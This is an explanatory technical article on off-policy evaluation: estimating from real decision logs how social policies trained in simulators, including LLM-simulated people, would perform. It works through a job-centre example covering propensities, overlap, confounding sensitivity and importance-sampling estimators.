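# Off-policy evaluation: checking simulator-trained social policies against records of real people

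## What the check does and what it assumes

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how well a decision rule would work in practice, using records of decisions that people or machines made under a different rule. A decision rule, which the field calls a *policy*, gives the probability of each available action for each person or situation. Websites use off-policy evaluation to judge a new way of choosing advertisements, based on records of old traffic, and medical researchers use closely related methods to compare treatment rules from patient records. Off-policy evaluation can also check social policies developed in a simulation of people, such as a rule for whom an employment office should coach or which families should get public housing first.

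The records form the *log*. Each entry gives the circumstances of a real case, the action taken and the outcome. The policy in force when the cases were recorded is the *logging policy*, and the new policy being tested is the *target policy*. The aim is to estimate the target policy's *value*, the average outcome it would produce in the real population, before anyone adopts it.

### How a policy comes out of a simulator

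A simulator here is anything that takes a person's circumstances and a possible action and predicts an outcome. Some simulators are sets of hand-written behavioural rules, some are statistical models fitted to past cases, and the newest use language models to play the part of individual people. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) points out that hand-written rules are laborious because the modeller has to anticipate and encode every factor that affects a decision. Language models avoid that work, but according to the same paper, most of the studies that introduced them did not calibrate them against observed behaviour.

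*Redesigning Service Level Agreements* (2024) describes how to find a policy for city services with a simulator: calibrate the simulator to historical records, choose a class of policies, search that class for the policy that scores best in simulation, and score that policy again on different inputs, such as those from another period. The last step catches a policy that happened to suit one year's caseload, but not an error in the simulator, because the same simulator produces both scores.

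Researchers have run such searches for quite different policies. In the AI Economist, described in the review *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2025), simulated citizens adapt their behaviour while a simulated planner learns a tax policy that balances income equality against productivity. *SRAP-Agent* (2024) simulates the allocation of public housing with language-model agents, then searches for the best allocation rule under a chosen objective. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on data from X and Weibo to act as social media users, and uses a learning algorithm to adjust what the simulated platform shows them. The goals were more contact between opposing viewpoints and less misinformation.

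A fitted statistical model can play the same role. *Active labour market policies for the long-term unemployed* (2021) estimates the effect of three programmes on each unemployed person and assigns each person to whichever option is predicted to yield the most days in regular employment. Job centres had placed about 16 per cent of these people in one of the three programmes. The unrestricted optimum places all but 0.09 per cent in one, and raises a single programme's share of the unemployed from 4 per cent to 67 per cent. Job centres could not pay for that, so the study also computes allocations that hold participation at its actual level. But the unrestricted result illustrates how far an optimised policy can move from anything in the records.

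### Why the simulated score may not hold

A search for high scores finds both actions that work well and actions that the simulator overrates, and the score does not show which are which. A simulator used to train a policy must predict accurately how each action changes the outcome, but modellers often test how lifelike the simulated people are instead. *SRAP-Agent*, for instance, relies on a Turing test.

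Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured both realism and accuracy on effects using the same simulated answers. Three language models simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 climate-related interventions. On individual answers, the models were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, barely worse than simple regressions. On the effects of the interventions, they were off by about 9 points, twice the error of the regressions. Across countries, the two kinds of error were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.10. When Li and Ji picked the prompt that gave the most realistic answers in the control group, the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. The models were small and long outdated, so the size of these errors should not be assumed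 to hold for current simulators, but the finding that realism and accuracy on effects can be unrelated is harder to dismiss.

*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reports similar evidence from a recent model. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to re-create two published experiments that told people how widely others share their concern about climate change. The model matched three of four human effects on intentions to within a margin fixed beforehand, but a prediction of no effect would have matched the same three. Beliefs about what others think changed by 0.065 standard deviations in the simulation and 0.351 in people, though the researchers singled out this comparison after seeing the data.

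No standard discount on simulator scores looks safe, because the evidence is split on whether simulators err in a consistent direction. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that language models tend to overestimate behavioural effects, and relays proposals to use them only for ranking interventions. Shao and colleagues detected no overestimation.

A simulator's accuracy may also depend on which policy is running. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026), which concerns products, not people, simulated one policy for a range of products. The simulated values tracked reality better for products that had operated under that policy than for products that had operated under an older one. This is suggestive evidence at most, because part of the gap comes from comparing the second group's simulated results under one policy with its real results under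 another.

A live trial, in which some people get the new policy and others the old, gives stronger evidence than off-policy evaluation where one is feasible, because it needs no assumptions about how the old decisions were made. But trials on real users can be "very expensive and time-consuming" (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*). Huang and colleagues add that on a social platform the harm comes to light only after deployment and may be irreversible. In medicine a trial can be unethical. Trials of social programmes can also take years. *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (2024), on Swiss programmes for the unemployed, measures success by months in employment during the third year after a programme starts, so a trial with that outcome would run for at least three years. The same study finds that caseworkers' actual assignments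 did little or no better than random ones, which suggests that a better rule could improve outcomes. Off-policy evaluation is useful before a trial, or where nobody can run one.

### Value and propensity in a worked example

Write x for what the log records about a person, a for an action, and Y(a) for the outcome that the person would have under action a. Everyone has one such potential outcome for each action, and only the one for the action actually taken ever becomes visible. If π(a|x) is the probability that policy π takes action a for a person with circumstances x, the value of the policy is

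V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a|x) Y(a) ],

where the sum runs over the available actions and E is the average over the real population. Saito, Aihara and colleagues (2021), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Decision Making Algorithms*, give the definition in this form. The *propensity* is the corresponding probability for the logging policy: the chance with which it took a given action in a given case.

In an invented example, a job centre has logged 10,000 clients, half of type A and half of type B, and each client's file records their type. The centre gives each client either coaching or an advice letter, and the outcome is 1 if the client finds a job and 0 otherwise. In the past it coached 20 per cent of type A and 80 per cent of type B.

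| Client type and action | Clients in the log | True job rate | Simulator's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, coaching | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| A, letter | 4,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B, coaching | 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B, letter | 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The simulator is accurate for two of the four combinations. It overrates coaching for type A by 20 percentage points and letters for type B by 5, so for type B it shows no difference between the two actions. Coaching costs more than a letter. The simulator-trained policy is therefore to coach everyone of type A and send letters to everyone of type B.

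The simulated value of this policy is (0.60 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.55, but its true value is (0.40 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.425. The old policy's value is 0.405, the average of job rates of 0.32 for type A and 0.49 for type B. The simulated value implies that 1,450 more of the 10,000 clients would find work than under the old policy, but the true increase is 200. The overall job rate rises slightly even though type B's rate falls from 0.49 to 0.45.

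Comparing the simulator's predictions with the centre's past results would have given little warning of its error on the new policy. The simulator predicts 0.43 for the old policy, which is only 2.5 percentage points too high. Its prediction for the new policy is 12.5 points too high, because that policy uses only the two combinations that the simulator gets wrong.

Off-policy evaluation tries to recover the 0.425 from the log without using the column of true rates. Of the 10,000 records, only the 2,000 for type A clients who got coaching and type B clients who got a letter are directly useful.

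### Three conditions

The estimate is reliable only if there is *no confounding* given what the log records, meaning that nothing outside the log influenced both the action and the outcome. For medical data, Taufiq (2024) explains in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* that the records must include all the information clinicians used to choose a treatment. The choice may also have been partly random, provided the randomness was unrelated to the outcome.

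Suppose someone deletes the column for client type from the job centre's log. The remaining data show a job rate of 48 per cent for coached clients and 33 per cent for clients who got a letter, a gap of 15 points. The true effect of coaching is 10 points for type A and 5 for type B, or 7.5 on average. The gap is twice the average effect because the centre mostly coached type B clients, who find work more easily anyway. With the column restored, an analyst can compare clients of the same type. But if caseworkers also chose whom to coach based on an unrecorded impression of each client's motivation, a similar distortion would remain, and the analyst generally couldn't detect it from the log alone.

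*Overlap* requires the logging policy to give positive probability to every action the target policy might take in the same kind of case, a condition Dudík and colleagues state formally. The job centre meets this condition because both actions the new policy would use have a propensity of 0.2. If the centre had never coached anyone of type A, the log would contain no outcomes for correcting the simulator's figure of 0.60. Overlap can be checked at least partly from the data, and it often fails for optimised policies.

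Writing a person's outcome as Y(a) assumes *no interference*, which means that the outcome depends on the action towards that person and not on the actions towards others. If coached clients take vacancies that other clients would have filled, Y(a) has no single value, and the rate observed when the centre coached a fifth of type A clients may be different if it coaches all of them.

Dudík and colleagues also assume that the population and its responses do not change over time. Even if the centre kept careful records during a boom, they may be of little use for evaluating a policy in a recession.

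Some logs meet the first two conditions by design. Saito and colleagues published more than 26 million records from a Japanese fashion retailer whose own software chose at random which items to recommend, so no hidden judgement about a shopper could affect the choice. In part of the data, every item had an equal chance. Public programmes seldom have such records. A caseworker's decision usually has no recorded probability, so an analyst has to estimate the propensities from the same files.

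### One-off decisions and sequences

The job centre decides once per client. This setting is called a *contextual bandit*. The policy takes one action per case, an outcome follows, and the next case is unaffected. Many social policies instead act on the same person repeatedly. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) treats monthly outreach to a service's clients as a series of decisions about how much contact each client gets. An action in March can then change both the final outcome and the circumstances of the April decision. Taufiq presents the one-off decision as a special case, a sequence with a single step.

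The conditions are harder to meet when a policy makes a sequence of decisions. At every step, there must be no unrecorded factor that influenced both the action and later outcomes, and overlap must hold for whole sequences of actions. Twelve monthly choices between contact and no contact allow 4,096 different sequences, so even a large log will contain few people whose sequence matches the one a given target policy would have chosen.

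### Where the method comes from

The central idea comes from survey sampling. Horvitz and Thompson showed in 1952 that a sample can give unbiased estimates even if some people were more likely to enter it than others, as long as each person is weighted by the inverse of their probability of inclusion. De Waal and Scholtus (2023) explain in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years* that these probabilities must be known and above zero. The second requirement corresponds to overlap in off-policy evaluation. Physicists had meanwhile developed importance sampling, which estimates an average under one probability distribution from samples of another. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) applied it to sequences of decisions in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, calling the logging policy the "behavior policy" and the new one the "target policy". Separately, Cassel, Särndal and Wretman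 combined weighting with a predictive model for surveys in 1976. From 1994, James Robins and colleagues developed augmented weighting for incomplete data, in which a model fills in the missing outcomes and weighted real outcomes correct the model. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) brought this combination into machine learning to evaluate policies in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*. They compared the problem to a poll that not everyone answers, where the pollster can give more weight to the kinds of people who rarely respond, predict the missing answers from age, sex and income, or do both.

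## Auditing the log before estimating anything

An off-policy estimate is only as reliable as its log, so analysts audit the log first. They find out how the old programme chose its actions, check or reconstruct the propensities, and measure how much of the log is relevant to the new policy. Most of this work doesn't use the outcomes, so an analyst can do it without knowing whether the result will favour the new policy.

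### How the programme chose its actions

The easiest log to use comes from a programme that chose actions partly at random and saved the probability of each choice, as the Japanese fashion retailer did. The analyst can check the saved probabilities against the recorded actions. If the software gave each client in a large group a 20 per cent chance of coaching, about 20 per cent of them should have received it. A clear mismatch suggests that staff overrode the software or that records are missing.

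Other programmes assigned people almost at random, for example by lottery or by which caseworker was on duty, but their logs still need checking. In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, Imbens and Xu (2024) reanalysed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players from the 1980s, which measured how prize size affected later earnings. Players who won different amounts already differed before they won, probably because some had bought more tickets or were more likely to answer the survey. Imbens and Xu could adjust well for these differences because the survey covered six years of earlier earnings. They then used a *placebo test*, which looked for an "effect" of the prize on earnings from before the draw, where none can exist. The test strongly supported the adjusted estimates.

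In most public programmes, a person made each decision using a file, a conversation and an impression, and the log records only part of that information. Logs of automated decisions can be incomplete too. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, describe how Facebook's software runs an auction whenever it can show someone an advertisement. To reconstruct the propensity, an analyst would need the probability that the advertisement entered the auction, won it and then appeared on screen. Platforms typically do not keep these data, because storing them for billions of auctions a day would be very expensive. A job centre makes far fewer decisions, so if its software ranks clients, it can cheaply save each score at the moment of decision, before anyone updates the client's file.

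### Estimating propensities from the records

If nobody saved the probabilities, the analyst estimates them by predicting the action from what the decision-maker knew at the time. With one simple variable, this only takes counting. The job centre coached 1,000 of its 5,000 type A clients, so the propensity is 0.2. With dozens of variables, analysts use logistic regression or a machine-learning method such as a random forest. They often predict each case with a model fitted to other cases, so that a case's own action does not influence its estimate. The model should leave out anything that happened after the decision. Attendance at a coaching session, for example, predicts coaching almost perfectly, but it could not have influenced the caseworker's decision to offer it.

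An estimated propensity is an average over people who look alike in the log, so it does not reflect the effect of a caseworker's unrecorded impressions. Suppose that half of the type A clients are motivated, and that caseworkers coached 30 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the others. With coaching, 50 per cent of the motivated clients and 30 per cent of the others find work, so coaching every type A client would give a job rate of 0.40, as before.

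The log contains 750 coached clients who were motivated and 250 who were not, and their combined job rate is 0.45. The analyst sees a propensity of 0.2 for everyone and has no reason to doubt it. The analyst therefore estimates the new policy's value at 0.45 instead of the true 0.425, and its gain over the old policy at 4.5 percentage points instead of 2. A log ten times larger would give the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error. Saved probabilities are much more useful than estimated ones because, with the real propensities of 0.3 and 0.1, the analyst could weight the two groups correctly and recover the true job rate under coaching, 0.40, even without data on motivation.

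### How adjusted estimates compare with trials

To test how much this matters, researchers take a randomised trial, replace its control group with people from outside the trial, and check whether they get the same result. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with the National Supported Work programme, which gave up to 12 months of training to Americans with very poor job prospects. In the trial, the programme raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys and applied the standard regressions of the time. Many of the estimates were large and negative, and tests of model fit gave little help in picking the right model.

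The comparison was hard because men in the trial had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while men in the surveys had earned $14,000 or $19,000. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba used propensities to select only comparable people from the surveys, and came close to the trial's result for a subset of the men. Imbens and Xu applied ten estimators, most of them more modern than LaLonde's, to that subset. With one survey, every estimate was positive and several were near the trial's $1,794. With the other, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. After they dropped people without a counterpart in the other group, the estimates from the second survey were all negative while the trial's estimate was $306, although the margins of error were too wide to rule out chance.

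They also ran a placebo test on earnings from 1975, before the training began. Every estimate that relied on survey data showed a large negative "effect". So the close match with the first survey was probably luck, and a researcher without the trial could not have known which survey to believe.

The estimates of individual effects were less accurate than the estimate of the average. Estimated effects for different kinds of men ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the trial data and from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the first survey, even though the survey's average was about right. Dropping men without a counterpart narrowed the survey's range, but it was still wider than the trial's. This is a problem for off-policy evaluation because a targeting policy selects people by their individual effects, so its value depends on getting those right.

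A job centre's own log should be easier to work with than LaLonde's surveys, since everyone in it came to the same office. Gordon and colleagues' advertising study is closer to that situation. Using 663 Facebook experiments, they compared users who saw an advertisement with users in the same targeted group who did not, adjusting for more than 5,000 recorded features. In the median experiment, the advertisement raised purchases by 5 per cent. Double machine learning, which combines flexible models of exposure and outcome, estimated 24 per cent, and propensity matching estimated 64 per cent. For early steps such as page views, the true effect was 29 per cent, and the two methods estimated 83 and 173 per cent respectively. The researchers attribute the errors more to missing data than to the models, which seems right given what the platform does not store.

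Medicine has a better record. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, cites two well-known comparisons in which observational studies did not systematically overstate the effects found in trials. *Using public clinical trial reports to evaluate observational study methods* (Steinberg, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2020) found that propensity weighting on insurance claims accurately reproduced relationships already known from trials. The study measured how many known relationships a method finds and how many of its findings are correct, which is an easier test than estimating the size of each effect correctly.

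The most relevant evidence for social programmes comes from development economics. *How Biased are Observational Methods in Practice?*, by Bernard, Bryan and colleagues, compared observational estimates with trial results across many programmes. The differences averaged zero but varied widely. A follow-up, *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?* (2024), used 44 trials to calculate how much wider confidence intervals should be to account for this variation. With the wider intervals, even an observational study with unlimited data could reliably detect only effects larger than 0.3 standard deviations. For an outcome such as finding a job, with a base rate near 40 per cent, that is about 15 percentage points, which is more than coaching's true effect of 10 points on type A clients.

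### Measuring overlap

Even perfect propensities are of little use if the old programme rarely did what the new policy would do. Write π₀ for the logging policy and π for the target policy. The *importance weight* of case i is

wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ),

the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by the logging policy's. If the target policy always takes one particular action for a given kind of person, the weight is zero for every case where the old programme did something else, and one over the propensity for the rest. Analysts compute three numbers from the weights and propensities.

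The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

The second number is the largest weight, which shows how much a single record can move the estimate. The third is the share of people for whom the old programme rarely or never took the action that the target policy would take. "Rarely" has to be defined by a cut-off, such as 5 per cent.

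In the job centre's log, 2,000 records match the new policy, and each has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The other 8,000 have a weight of zero. The weights sum to 10,000 and their squares to 50,000, so the effective sample size is 10,000² / 50,000 = 2,000, or 20 per cent of the log. The largest weight is 5 and nobody falls below the 5 per cent cut-off, so the overall result is reasonably good.

Suppose the centre had coached only 2 per cent of type A clients. The log would contain 100 type A clients who were coached, with a weight of 50 each, and 1,000 type B clients who got a letter, with a weight of 5 each. That makes 1,100 matching records, but the effective sample size is only 364, because the estimate for half the population depends on 100 people. Counting matching records would miss most of this loss of precision. Half of all clients would also fall below the cut-off.

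### When the diagnostics work

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) tested whether these numbers predict real errors. Its target policies score everyone by the predicted benefit of treatment and treat the highest scorers until the budget runs out. Many simulator-trained policies would work the same way. Li used five datasets: one synthetic, one with real people and simulated outcomes, and three from randomised trials. Li constructed logs from these datasets using invented logging policies, so the propensities were known exactly.

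The logging policies differed in sharpness, meaning how steeply the chance of treatment rose with a person's score, and in which score they used: the target policy's own, a rival model's, or one unrelated to the target. Li then estimated each target policy's value by weighting the real outcomes, and counted a failure when the typical error exceeded 10 per cent of the true value or, for the trial data, of a reference estimate. The results below are for the sharpest logging.

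| Score used by the logging policy | Median largest weight | Median effective sample fraction | Failures of weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target policy's own | 4.0 | 0.56 | 8% |
| A rival model's | 16.2 | 0.42 | 13% |
| Unrelated to the target | 50.0 | 0.19 | 32% |

Sharpness alone hardly mattered. When the logging policy used the target's own score, the median effective fraction stayed between 0.52 and 0.56 across the range tested. It fell when the two policies disagreed about whom to treat. A nearly deterministic old policy can therefore produce a good log for evaluating a new policy that mostly agrees with it, but a very poor one for evaluating a policy that doesn't.

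Two policies that use the same score can still disagree about whom to treat. Li's logging policies treated people with above-average scores more often than not, whatever the budget. If the budget covers only the top tenth, a very sharp logging policy nearly always treats people between the average and the top tenth, whom the target policy would leave out. The effective fraction fell to 0.06 when Li extended the test to policies this sharp. The same sharpness raised it to 0.96 once Li moved the logging policy's midpoint to the budget cut-off.

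Across 540 combinations of dataset, policy, budget and logging, lower effective fractions went with larger errors (correlation −0.41). Li also derived a warning rule from these data and applied it to new simulated outcomes. The rule flagged 21 per cent of cases. Of those, 52 per cent were failures, compared with 7 per cent of the rest. But the rule's thresholds depended on the size of the log, and in another set of tests with about 5,000 records per log, no case failed. The rule would flag the job centre because its fraction of 0.2 is below Li's threshold of 0.36, yet 2,000 effective cases give a standard error of only about 1.1 percentage points.

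The diagnostics were much weaker within a single log, which is all that most agencies have. Li ranked 12 combinations of policy and budget on each of 450 logs. The median correlation between effective fraction and error was −0.11, and the correlation had the right sign in only 58 per cent of logs. So an agency can use the diagnostics to decide which log to collect or buy, but they are little help in judging which of several candidate policies has the most trustworthy estimate.

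These results used exact propensities. Li repeated the test with estimated ones, which did more harm than anything else in the benchmark. The last column below gives the probability that the effective sample size ranks a failing case as riskier than a sound one, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

| Source of the propensities | Failures of weighting | Chance of ranking a failure as riskier |
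|---|---|---|
| Exact | 6.3% | 0.85 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 62.8% | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression | 46.3% | 0.54 |
| Overall treatment rate for everyone | 37.2% | 0.05 |

With the crudest estimate, which gives everyone the same propensity, the effective sample size was almost perfectly backwards as a diagnostic, and the worst cases looked the safest. All the non-zero weights are equal under that estimate, so the effective sample size just counts the records that match the target policy. Matches are most common where a sharp logging policy agrees with the target, which is also where the true propensities are most extreme and a constant estimate is most wrong. The diagnostic still worked with the flexible model, but that model produced the most failures because it created some very large weights. A good overlap score therefore doesn't show that the propensities are right. Doubly robust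 estimates, which combine weighting with an outcome model, hardly changed when Li swapped exact propensities for estimated ones.

The benchmark has limits. Li constructed every log, and no logging policy acted on hidden information. The failures therefore come from poor modelling alone, and confounding would add to them. Li describes the propensities as unusually hard to estimate, so 37 to 63 per cent is closer to a bad case than a typical one. No propensity was below 0.02, so the weights could not exceed 50 and the benchmark did not test actions that the old programme never took. One of the five datasets provided only 132 to 203 records per log.

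The 10 per cent threshold is also too lenient for many decisions. In a further check on 11,400 pairs of twins, where the data record both twins' survival, disagreement between policies reduced overlap as before, but no weighted estimate was off by 10 per cent. The usual error was 1.6 per cent of the value, which was 62 per cent of the gap between the best and worst policies. At the job centre, the new policy is worth 0.425 and the old one 0.405, so an error of 5 per cent is enough to cancel the gain.

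### Testing how much hidden confounding would change the answer

No diagnostic based on weights can detect an unrecorded reason for a decision. Analysts can use *sensitivity analysis* to work out how strong such a reason would have to be to overturn the conclusion. A common version sets a limit, Γ, on the factor by which the true odds of an action could differ from the estimated odds for people who look the same in the log. Setting Γ to 1 assumes no hidden confounding, while setting it to 2 allows the true odds to be anywhere from half to double the estimate. The analyst then finds the most and least favourable results that the limit allows.

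In the confounded version of the job centre's log, 450 of the 1,000 coached type A clients found work. Each coached client has an estimated weight of 5, because the 1,000 stand for all 5,000 clients of that type. The least favourable case is that the 450 had a better chance of coaching than the estimate suggests, and so deserve less weight. For a propensity of 0.2, the smallest weight that Γ allows is 1 + 4/Γ, which gives a lowest possible job rate of

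450 × (1 + 4/Γ) / 5,000 = 0.09 × (1 + 4/Γ).

If the estimate for type B is unchanged, the new policy beats the old one only if type A's rate with coaching is above 0.36. The formula gives 0.36 when Γ is 1.33. So the apparent gain could vanish if clients who found work had a 25 per cent chance of coaching and those who didn't had about 17 per cent, a difference that a little favouritism could produce.

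The caseworkers in the example showed more favouritism than this, with a Γ of 2.25, but the new policy is still better. The method is pessimistic because it assumes that the hidden factor predicts perfectly who will find work, whereas motivation predicts it only loosely. A low Γ therefore means that the log is not enough to determine whether the new policy is better.

The analyst also can't determine from the log which Γ is realistic. One option is to measure how strongly the recorded factors influenced decisions and assume that the hidden ones had no more influence. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) proposes a way to use trials to put a lower bound on the strength of confounding. If a trial showed that coaching gives type A clients a job rate of 0.40, and the estimate from the log was 0.45, the formula above would imply a Γ of at least 1.16, ignoring sampling error.

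### Adding a small randomised sample

Even a small trial can make a confounded log more useful, but only if the analyst knows something about the log's bias. Wu, Salazar and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* that if the bias could be anything, the best combined estimate is the trial's result alone, however large the log. If the bias has a known average and a known spread γ, the best combined estimate corrects the log's estimate for the average bias and weights it in proportion to 1/(σ² + γ²). Here σ is the ordinary standard error of the log's estimate, which shrinks as the log grows, while γ stays the same.

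Suppose the estimate of the new policy's gain is 2 points from a trial with about 400 of the job centre's clients, with a standard error of 5, and 4.5 points from the log, with a standard error of 1. If biases in such logs average zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, the log estimate gets 71 per cent of the weight, and the combined estimate is 3.8 with a standard error of 2.7. If the standard deviation of the biases is 20 points, the log estimate gets 6 per cent of the weight.

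Wu and colleagues propose learning the average and spread of the bias from *calibration studies*, which apply the same observational method to effects known to be zero. An analyst at the job centre might estimate the "effect" of coaching on earnings from before the coaching began. This works only if the bias in the calibration studies resembles the bias in the real question, which is hard to verify. Trying to learn the bias from the observational studies themselves is harmful because it shrinks the estimate's stated uncertainty without moving the estimate from where the trial put it.

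Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study how to compare language models from usage records when users choose the model themselves. A user who likes short answers may pick a model known for them and also rate it more highly. They therefore combine the log with a simulator and a small experiment. The simulator reruns each model on stored requests to produce the answers it would have given, and the experiment assigns models at random to measure how users rate such answers. They prove that the simulator and experiment are enough to determine each model's value, and that the log only makes the estimate more precise.

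The proof holds only if the simulator reproduces each model's output exactly as users would have received it and hidden user traits don't affect that output. Rerunning software can meet these conditions, but simulating people generally can't, because a client's motivation affects both the coaching session and what follows it. The result therefore doesn't justify a job centre replacing the log with simulated clients.

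One estimation method that Jin and Syrgkanis test does not depend on the simulator and carries over more easily. It fits a single outcome model to both the log and the experiment, and sets the log's weight by checking predictions against randomised cases held back from the fit. In a test on news summaries with 2,000 log entries, this method lost 0.0128 points of quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, relative to always choosing the best model. Using the experiment alone lost 0.0170 with 20 randomised ratings but only 0.0121 with 200, so a fairly small experiment made the log unnecessary. Using the log alone also lost 0.0128, which suggests that confounding did little harm in this benchmark. Jin and Syrgkanis constructed both the log and the experiment by resampling stored results.

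Organisations that have run many trials can learn from them directly. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) trained a model on 2,226 Meta experiments to predict how many extra sales or other responses a campaign produces per dollar. On campaigns outside the training data, it explained 88 per cent of the variation, against 19 per cent for a standard industry measure that credits the last advertisement a customer clicked. Few public agencies have run even a dozen trials of the same kind of programme. Most could still choose at random between two actions when caseworkers see no clear reason to prefer either for a client, and record the probabilities used.

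## Estimating value by reweighting real outcomes

Once every record has a weight, an analyst can estimate the new policy's value from real outcomes alone. The method is *importance sampling*. For a log of n cases with weights wᵢ and outcomes rᵢ, the estimate is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ.

The simulator's predictions play no part in the calculation.

### Why the weights give the right answer

Take all the people with circumstances x. The old programme gave them action a with probability π₀(a|x), so their average weighted outcome is

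E[w r | x] = Σₐ π₀(a|x) × [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] × E[Y(a)|x] = Σₐ π(a|x) E[Y(a)|x].

The propensities cancel, and averaging over x gives V(π). The estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many logs of the same kind would equal V(π). The derivation requires overlap and no confounding, two of the conditions set out earlier. Where overlap fails, the formula in effect counts the missing outcomes as zero.

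In the job centre's log, 400 of the 1,000 type A clients who got coaching found work, and so did 450 of the 1,000 type B clients who got a letter. Each of these records has a weight of 5, so the estimate is 5 × 850 / 10,000 = 0.425, with a standard error of about 0.014. The simulator's score of 0.55 is about nine standard errors higher, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

The log is enough to reject the simulator's score, but not to establish that the new policy beats the old one. The old policy's value in the same log is 0.405, so the estimated gain is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.3 points.

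Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts. Write v for the average outcome of an action in given circumstances and σ² for the variance of outcomes around that average. Then

Var(V̂) = (1/n) { E[w² σ²] + Var[w v] }.

The σ² term comes from chance variation in individual outcomes, which the squared weights magnify. The other term comes from which people and actions happened to be logged, and would remain even if outcomes were perfectly predictable. At the job centre, this second term accounts for 37 per cent of the variance. A good model of outcomes can remove most of that share, which is one reason to use the doubly robust estimator.

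### Accepting some bias for a steadier estimate

The weights should average 1, as *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) points out, but in any single log their average is usually slightly off. Suppose the job centre had, by chance, coached 1,100 type A clients instead of 1,000, with the same job rate. The plain estimate would rise to 0.445, although coaching works no better than before. The plain estimate of the share *without* work would be 0.605, so the two shares would add up to 105 per cent.

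The *self-normalised* estimator avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases:

V̂ = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

This version gives 0.424 with the extra coached clients. On the original log it gives 0.425, the same as the plain version, but with a standard error of 0.011 instead of 0.014. The standard error of the gain over the old policy falls from 1.3 points to 1.0.

Self-normalising introduces some bias in small logs. In a log with one usable record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that person's outcome, however unusual the person was. The bias shrinks as the log grows, and *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) derives a bound on it that falls to zero. Precup and colleagues explain that the estimator is usually steadier because a rare case with a huge weight enlarges the denominator as well as the numerator. But self-normalising doesn't always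 reduce the error. In the simulations of *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023), it helped in some settings with very large weights, made little difference in others, and sometimes made the error slightly worse.

Analysts can also limit the weights directly by *clipping*, which replaces every weight above a chosen threshold with the threshold. A harsher version, which Agarwal and Kakade also describe, gives those records a weight of zero. The table applies clipping to the thinner version of the job centre's log, in which the centre coached only 2 per cent of type A clients and each of those 100 people has a weight of 50. The true value is still 0.425.

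| Estimator | Typical estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.425 | 0.033 |
| Self-normalised | 0.425 | 0.026 |
| Clipped at 25 | 0.325 | 0.019 |
| Clipped at 25, then self-normalised | 0.433 | 0.019 |

Clipping alone cuts the standard error by more than 40 per cent but makes the estimate 10 points too low, because it removes half of the weight on coached clients. Self-normalising afterwards spreads the missing weight over the remaining clients, mostly type B. The result looks good here only because the two groups have similar job rates. If coaching had worked far worse for type A than letters did for type B, the same procedure would have hidden much of the failure.

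When outcomes can't be negative, clipping without self-normalising can only lower the estimate. That error is cautious if the outcome is finding work, but dangerous if the outcome is a harm such as eviction, because the new policy will look safer than it is. The analyst can calculate the largest possible bias. In the thinner log, clipping removed 25 units of weight from each of 100 records out of 10,000, so it could have lowered the estimated job rate by at most 25 percentage points.

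### Sequences of decisions

If a policy acts on the same person repeatedly, the weight of a complete history is the product of the ratios at every step:

ρ = Πₜ π(aₜ|hₜ) / π₀(aₜ|hₜ),

where hₜ is everything on record before decision t. The proof of unbiasedness still works, with a whole series of actions in place of a single one.

Suppose the job centre tosses a fair coin each month, for ten months, to decide whether to contact a client. The new policy is deterministic. Each month in which the old and new decisions agree has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2, so a history that agrees throughout has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Every other history has a weight of zero. Of 10,000 histories, about 10 agree throughout. If the new policy's true value is 0.425, the plain estimate has a standard error of about 21 percentage points. Reducing that to the 1.4 points of the one-off case would take about 2.2 million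 histories. The log is otherwise ideal, because the propensities are known exactly and hidden motives did not influence them.

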